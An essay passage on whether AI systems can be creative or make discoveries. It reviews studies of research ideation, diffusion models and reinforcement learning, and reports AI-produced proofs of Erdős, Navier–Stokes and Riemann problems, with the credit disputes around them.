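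The models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the same 100 requests and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. Between the earliest and latest releases, the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests. The researchers embedded each list of uses as a whole, so some of the larger fall could come from models laying out their lists more similarly. The study can't show what caused either fall, though companies train on overlapping text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

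All of this concerns what models usually produce, which may be much narrower than what they can produce. Albalak and colleagues trained their steering model to write short prompts for one small model. When they used it with four commercial models it had never been paired with, the number of distinct answers rose by a factor of 4.5 to 10, with slightly better quality scores. Some of the narrowing probably comes from training after the prediction stage. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research in which models did worse on tasks that need unpredictable output after developers trained them to be helpful, but it also cites a 2026 study that found an advantage for preference-trained models after accounting for quality.

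### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research idea is a better test than a metaphor because it has to be new to a field and can fail. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-technology researchers for one project idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, wrote 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics and ranked them. The team had a model rewrite all the ideas in the same style to hide who had written what from the 79 expert reviewers. On average, the reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84.

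However, the people did not generally submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the participants placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. When the researchers split the reviewers into halves and compared which ideas each half ranked high or low, the halves agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the AI generated were distinct.

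Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of these ideas to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
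|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Novelty scores fell even though running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original, so the first reviewers may have mistaken an unfamiliar description for a new idea. That fits a 2025 study by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, in which experts looked for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and judged that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes the pattern as published methods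 under new terminology and in a different order.

These results come from a model released in June 2024, and current models are much more capable. Using an AI judge would make the study easier to repeat, but AI judges are poor at assessing research ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that language models consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel when human experts did not, and often failed to notice when a question was narrow or stuck close to its source. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared model judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the experts', and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation. Sutton's complaint about systems that generate without evaluating therefore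 still applies to a model that writes thousands of ideas.

### How image models make new pictures

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, a 2024 paper by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, explains how one kind of image generator produces new images, something that comparisons with people don't reveal. A diffusion model learns to recover pictures from versions with random noise added. To make a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

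A perfectly trained model would never make anything new. Its best guess at the clean picture is an average of all the training pictures, in which picture i has the weight

w = exp(−d²/2σ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all training pictures)

where d is the distance from the noisy picture to picture i (suitably rescaled) and σ measures the noise. Suppose there are only two training pictures, with d² equal to 100 and 110. When σ² is 100, they get weights of 51% and 49%. When σ² has fallen to 1, the nearer picture gets 99.3%. By the end of the process the model has copied a training picture.

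Real models avoid this because their networks can't compute that average. A convolutional network, the kind that Kamb and Ganguli studied, computes each pixel mainly from the patch around it and treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs. Different parts of the picture therefore move towards different training pictures. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring pieces match but the whole may resemble nothing in the data. For example, a shirt might have one picture's collar and another's sleeve. If each of 16 regions could come from any of 1,000 training pictures, there would be 10^48 combinations, though most would not fit together.

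Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula that uses the training pictures but doesn't require training a network. Given the same starting noise, the formula predicted the pictures that trained networks made, accounting for around 95% of the variation in a typical case. It also explains why such models sometimes draw extra sleeves or limbs. The network draws each part of a picture based only on the area around it, and each extra sleeve fits its own surroundings.

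Here the networks produce new pictures because they fail to imitate perfectly, and the process is combinational in Boden's sense. But the theory works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. It accounted for about 77% of the variation in a typical picture from such a network. Language models rely on attention throughout, so we can't assume that they also work by fitting together local pieces.

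### Planning a punchline

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan et al., 2025) raises the concern that next-token training doesn't teach a language model to plan. Someone who writes the joke "What shoes do spies wear? Sneakers" presumably thinks of "sneakers" first and then a question that leads to it. A model trained on the finished joke sees the question first, so it can learn to predict the answer without learning how anyone thought of the pair.

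One of their artificial tasks has the same form. The researchers invented a set of parents, each with several children, and trained models on strings that name two siblings and then their parent. The models then had to generate new strings, and were scored on the proportion that were correct, different from one another and absent from the training data. Because the researchers had made up all the data, they could check this exactly, which nobody can do for a research idea.

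Models trained to predict the next token produced fewer such strings than models trained to predict several tokens at once, which couldn't use the siblings to predict the parent. Putting a random string at the start of each training example, and a new one at the start of each request, also produced variety. This worked about as well as sampling at a higher temperature, and sometimes better.

The ordinary models did produce some new correct strings, so next-token training doesn't rule out originality in this limited sense. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can write the answer "sneakers" in its notes before composing the question, so the order of words in the finished joke matters less. The models can also learn from the tasks what counts as a good answer, because every example has the same form, but an original idea in science may not have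 the form of any earlier one.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks large models, like writing and libraries, pass on what people already know. In 2023 she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy contrasted this imitation with innovation, which requires finding out how the world works. Children do that by exploring and experimenting, and can then use what they learn to do something new.

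In their experiment, children aged 3 to 7, adults and several language models had to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is the object that goes with a compass, but the teapot can be used to draw the circle. When asked which object goes with the compass, GPT-4 chose the expected one 83% of the time, close to the children's 88% and the adults' 85%. When asked how to draw the circle, GPT-4 chose the useful object 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the children, 96% for the adults and between 9% and 61% for the other models.

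GPT-4 was already fairly close to the children, and the older models failed partly because they did not understand the question. The test also lists the right answer among three options, so neither people nor models have to come up with the idea of using a teapot themselves. A harder test by Yufei Tian and colleagues (2024) used more than 1,600 everyday problems that required unusual uses of objects. People did well on problems from familiar settings and worse on ones that needed specialist knowledge. The models attempted more kinds of problem but often suggested physically impossible actions.

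*Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite of what Gopnik's contrast would predict. The researchers asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products. In half the cases, the inventor had to take inspiration from something chosen at random, such as a cactus for a backpack. People tended to borrow how the thing looked or felt, whereas the models tended to borrow how it worked. About a thousand people rated the ideas and, on average, found the models' more original. The random inspiration reliably helped people but helped only the highest-rated models, and only when the source was remote enough. The researchers suggest that models may already reach many distant ideas without help.

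That is evidence against the claim that models only learn surface associations. It is weaker evidence on Gopnik's main point, about learning something new from the world. Nobody built the products, and the research projects show that first impressions of an idea can be very misleading. The models could use facts about how a cactus works because people had already discovered them and written them down.

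### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

AlphaGo Zero went beyond human play through reinforcement learning, so many people hoped the same method would take language models beyond human text. The usual evidence that it does is a higher score on mathematics or programming problems after training. A higher score could mean that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it used to find occasionally.

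Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 60 problems and a 1% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. It solves about 18% of the problems on the first try and 97% within 256 tries. If training raises its chance on the easier problems to 90% and cuts its chance on the harder ones to zero, its first-try score triples to 54%, but it now solves only 60% within 256 tries.

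Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after developers trained them on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of programming problems, training raised the first-try score from about 24% to 28%, but over 128 tries the original model solved about 50% and the trained one about 43%. The original models also already gave reasonable probabilities to the trained models' correct solutions. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

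Aayush Karan and Yilun Du (2025) gave another reason to think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. Without changing a model's weights, they used a sampling method that favours whole answers with high probability under the model, much as a low temperature favours likely tokens. First-try scores were close to those from reinforcement learning on several tests, and higher on some.

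When k is large, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. The answer to a question in the American competition AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include it about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning on a larger scale, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The trained models stayed ahead on that measure even with many tries.

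How long a model trains, and on what, may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They report that the trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many tries they gave it. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original model already handled well, training narrowed the range it could solve. Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) studied several models, including Nvidia's, and found that trained models generally lost more solutions than they gained.

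Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test using made-up operations on strings of letters. They first taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two operations in a row. The model learned to combine pairs of operations it had never seen combined, and made some progress on longer chains. Neither reinforcement learning on single operations nor training the model to copy correct solutions to the two-step problems produced this small skill.

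This could happen even though reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from. Suppose a problem requires two steps, and a model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost always fail. But if the model practices each step on easier problems until it gets each right half the time, it will solve the combined problem one time in four. Training could then reward those successes and move on to harder problems. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, and a language model needs a similar supply of problems that it can nearly solve.

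Whether further training gives a language model a new ability depends on how many tries the original model is allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking, training can't add an answer that was impossible before. By that standard, a model trained only on text from before 1915 could write Einstein's field equations. But if it would do so only once in 10^50 attempts, nobody would ever see them. Training that raised the chance to one in a hundred would make them likely to appear within a few hundred attempts.

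## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show

A model that finds the right answer once in a few hundred attempts is only useful if there is a way to distinguish that answer from the wrong ones. In mathematics, a computer can often do this. A person or a model writes the proof in a programming language called Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, so somebody has to check that separately. The other sciences have no check as reliable, and the evidence about AI discoveries in them is much more limited.

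### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published work that Bloom had missed. His site listed the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's literature search was useful, but none of the solutions it found were new.

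AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. Many were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. A few were famous. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a finite set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. But AI companies often didn't disclose how many problems their models had failed to solve, what the attempts cost or how much people helped.

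Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* measured the success rate of five models on the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. (Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.) Bloom picked the remaining problems he considered most difficult and interesting. He thought that a person who settled any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

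A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Epoch made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and other changes to the setup. Across all of Epoch's attempts, Astra settled five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
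|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

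Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns how small the numbers in a set can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. Powers of 2 such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Before Astra, the best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its proof builds the sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

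Problem 74 concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Mathematicians colour the points so that no two joined points share a colour, and ask how many colours they need. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece of it came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces come close enough, three colours are always enough. It succeeded in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs contain three distinct arguments. Such variety would be surprising if the model were reciting a proof from its training data, and nobody had published one.

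Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving one. All its attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. By contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reports that finding ten results with an internal version of Astra cost about $2,000, or $200 each. The problems were different, the two figures use different prices, and Epoch's attempts had to include a Lean proof. But much of the difference is probably because Epoch's figure includes everything it spent on problems that Astra never solved, while OpenAI's is the cost of finding these ten solutions.

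Epoch's test may also understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. The disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it used a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

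Progress since then has been fast. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A solution to an open problem is new, but the ideas in it may not be. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a new idea.

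### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families of related results, in fields from number theory to theoretical computer science. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. If the claims are right, the model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. The true number could be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough.

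About 42% of the 372 had a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. People have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it reflects only errors found within days, and careful review of a major result can take years.

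These results go well beyond what AlphaEvolve and similar programs do. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the 372 are proofs or disproofs of general statements, so the model had to find an argument instead of an object that a computer can score.

It's less clear how much help the model had. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include two of the most important results. OpenAI also said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published the prompts for only ten results, and nobody outside the company can use the model. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland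 advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them.

Mathematicians' reactions ranged from awe to disgust. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had proved the AI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. As a journal editor, the colleague would have thrown it straight in the bin. These reactions are compatible, since a proof can be both important and nearly unreadable. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted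 called the release the beginning of a process of human understanding.

### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

OpenAI's best-documented result is its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September 2026. Enough people have described its history to show who contributed which parts.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main one is

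∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure divided by its density, ν measures its viscosity and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. OpenAI's system proved C and D, which say that a flow can blow up when a smooth force acts on the fluid.

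So people both posed the problem and invented the strategy. It's easy to write down a flow that speeds up without limit and use the equation to work out which force f would produce it. But that force would normally become infinite too, and the problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the key idea to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They add up infinitely many layers of flow in an "infinite cascade", in which each layer is well behaved but the total blows up. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. However, their force was not smooth, so somebody still had to build a cascade that blew up under a smooth force.

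OpenAI's agents produced a solution in which a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

People steered the agents throughout. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. When one group solved a related question about the Euler equations, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. Astra took another 17 hours to write and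 check the Lean version.

The researchers started this work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had actually solved a version of the Euler problem with a smooth force, using several companies' models. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI or its agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, and outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

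Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. In Boden's terms the agents' work looks exploratory, because they took an existing method further than its inventors had. It was not copying, because the two people who knew the method best had not managed the last step. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

The written paper may not describe the proof that Lean checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works were studying a different one.

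On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper with the stronger claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. As of late November, they had not released the numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside their team had checked the proof.

### Is a correct proof an explanation?

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2, which implies an error of at most roughly x^(1/2). The October result that Kontorovich admired was a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above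 7/8, which would allow an error of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, those errors are about 10^12 and 10^21, ignoring smaller factors.

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two other tools had confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Experts had already examined that version. The result is about as certain as a new result in mathematics has ever been.

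But Alpöge can't fully explain why the proof works. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and an understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things".

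Hardly any mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford. They might have learned why from a proof, because a good proof often connects a result to ideas that also explain other results. Lean's kernel doesn't require such connections, and it will accept a valid proof with a million pointless steps. Alpöge says that his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. By Deutsch's standard, a proof like that is easy to vary, because someone could replace or remove large parts of it and still reach the same conclusion.

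Not all AI proofs are like this. Astra's solution to Problem 74 is elementary. It deletes a few lines from the graph at a time until two colours are enough, then puts them back in stages while controlling where a third colour goes. A mathematician who reads it can see why three colours are enough. People have also produced proofs that explain very little. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians were disappointed for the same reason as Maynard. Whether a proof explains anything therefore depends on the proof itself, and a checker that only tests validity can't determine whether it does.

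Explanations may also come later. Bloom's work on Problem 1 is a small example, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. If someone does, Claude will deserve part of the credit, just as an experimenter deserves some of the credit for a theory that explains a strange result. Claude may already have had an explanation and buried it in 17 million lines, but nobody has shown that.

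### Solving a problem and forming a concept

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory shows how much a proof can rely on a plan someone else had already made. Physicists use this theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity. The Millennium Prize Problem on the theory has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and the second, known as the mass gap, is to prove that it predicts no massless particles. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. In November, a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied, though it also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

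Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar programme for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is far off.

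Witten's remark is valuable because he made it in advance. People who think AI only recombines published work have rarely said what it couldn't do. If an AI system soon solved the mass gap problem with no research programme to follow, these people would find that hard to explain. If AI systems kept completing existing programmes and made no progress elsewhere, that would support their view.

Solving a problem that someone else has posed can also require a new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out when an equation can be solved using only ordinary arithmetic and roots, a question others had posed. He used the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use for many other purposes. A model that finds a long proof must also come up with many intermediate statements that nobody gave it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that finding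 the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Models that find long proofs must therefore be doing some of the work he considers hard.

AI systems have not clearly introduced a new mathematical framework, as Galois did. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery that had. The results since then are far more impressive, but it's too early to know whether any of them introduced one. A good sign would be mathematicians using a definition from an AI's proof to solve other problems. That could take years, particularly for proofs that nobody has managed to read.

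### Discovery without a proof checker

In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had, by its own account, shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because a model can help with a discovery after someone has shown it most of the answer. To find out what Claude added, someone would have to compare its conclusions with what the group had told it. The dispute resembles the one between Buckmaster and OpenAI, but in mathematics people can at least agree that the theorem is true while arguing about credit.

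A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using research questions from unpublished work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original researchers then reviewed and rejected both. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original researchers may have preferred answers like their own. Still, the study shows that agents can do all the engineering for a project without producing research that experts accept.

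A newer test is more favourable to AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, describes TasteVal, a benchmark of "research taste" by P-Zero Research. It has eight tasks from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. For each task, a model repeatedly designs experiments, looks at the results and decides what to try next. The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with at least two experts on each task.

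The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a "compute multiplier" of 2.30 relative to the experts, which presumably means that the experts would have needed 2.3 times as much computing power to do as well. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be quite small or very large. Its cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. P-Zero estimates that the models' taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025.

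P-Zero defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problems, because people have already chosen the problem in every task. AI development also suits an AI unusually well, because a computer can run an experiment and score the result. A chemist might wait weeks for a result and still be unsure whether the sample was contaminated. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models can choose useful experiments when feedback is quick and clear, but weak evidence about discovery elsewhere.

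### The Einstein test

Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art*, reports that Hassabis sees true creativity as forming a concept that doesn't merely extrapolate from what people already know. Rediscovering relativity from the evidence Einstein had, which Hassabis calls the Einstein test, requires such a concept. Albergotti writes that today's models would "probably not" pass.

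Hassabis thinks that models may need a better understanding of the physical world. He told Albergotti that imagination is a type of simulation, and Einstein did reason by imagining what people would see from fast-moving trains. Results from a benchmark called Humanity's Sixth Sense are some evidence that models are weak in this area. Its questions are about what a picture or video implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether more books would fit in a bookcase. Clark reports that people answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. But this doesn't show that better visual reasoning would lead to new theories, since most people can answer such questions and hardly any of them have made a discovery in physics.

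Hassabis's suggestion of training a model only on text from before a certain year is technically possible. In 2025, Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, trained small models on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. When he prompted one with the year 1834, it wrote about protests in London, and he later found that such protests had taken place. A team that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth built Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each. The model with the earliest cutoff was trained on text up to 1913. Grigorian wanted his models to write like Victorians, and the Ranke team wanted to study how people in the past saw their world, so neither was looking for new physics.

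The first difficulty in using such a model for the Einstein test would be keeping later knowledge out. Libraries sometimes give a reprint the date of the original book, so a text dated 1905 might include an introduction written in 1960. Developers also have to teach the model to answer questions, using examples written by people who know about relativity or by models trained on texts about it. A questioner can reveal even more, since asking the model whether gravity and acceleration might be equivalent would give it the idea that Einstein had in 1907.

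Old text is also scarce. The Ranke team trained each model on about 80 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, whose design Ranke-4B uses, on about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model trained on so little text would probably fail the Einstein test because it was bad at physics, regardless of what language models in general can do. Researchers could have a modern model write more text in an old style, but its knowledge of relativity might leak into the text.

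If they solved these problems and a model trained on text up to 1911 proposed a new theory of gravity, someone would still have to decide whether the model had passed. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that was consistent with special relativity and with the link between gravity and acceleration. It was a serious rival to Einstein's draft theory, but it predicted that Mercury's perihelion would drift slowly backwards. A model that came up with Nordström's theory would have formed a new concept and produced better physics than nearly anyone alive in 1911, but it would still fail a test that required general relativity.

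A pass would also be hard to interpret if researchers sampled a million theories and picked out Einstein's, since they would be using knowledge that nobody had in 1911. They would have to let the model choose its own best theory, or choose one themselves using only the evidence of the time. Researchers would learn little from a failure unless they compared the model with people, because thousands of physicists had much the same evidence as Einstein and almost none came close to his theory.

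Open problems avoid leaks because they have no known answer to leak. Quantum gravity, Altman's example for GPT-8, would be an Einstein test of this kind. However, physicists cannot yet use experiments to decide between the existing theories of quantum gravity, so they would have to judge a model's theory largely by how well it explained what they already knew.

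## Could a system be superintelligent without creating explanations?

A machine that could never pass the Einstein test might still be very powerful. In his 2022 interview with Deutsch, Patel asked about a program trained on financial history and told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market. Patel said it wouldn't be an AGI but would seem to be a very powerful AI.

Deutsch replied that the program would deserve no credit for the money. The value, he said, would lie in the builder's idea of how to search for trades too complicated for anyone else to try. He argued that a person could also get rich by inventing the paperclip, and nobody would call the paperclip intelligent. Patel pointed out that programs like AlphaZero start as almost blank networks, so the program itself would have worked out which trades to make. Deutsch thought this was possible in chess but not in the economy, where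 most value comes from new knowledge. For example, somebody had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people thought it wouldn't work. He said an AGI could have that idea, but no lesser AI could.

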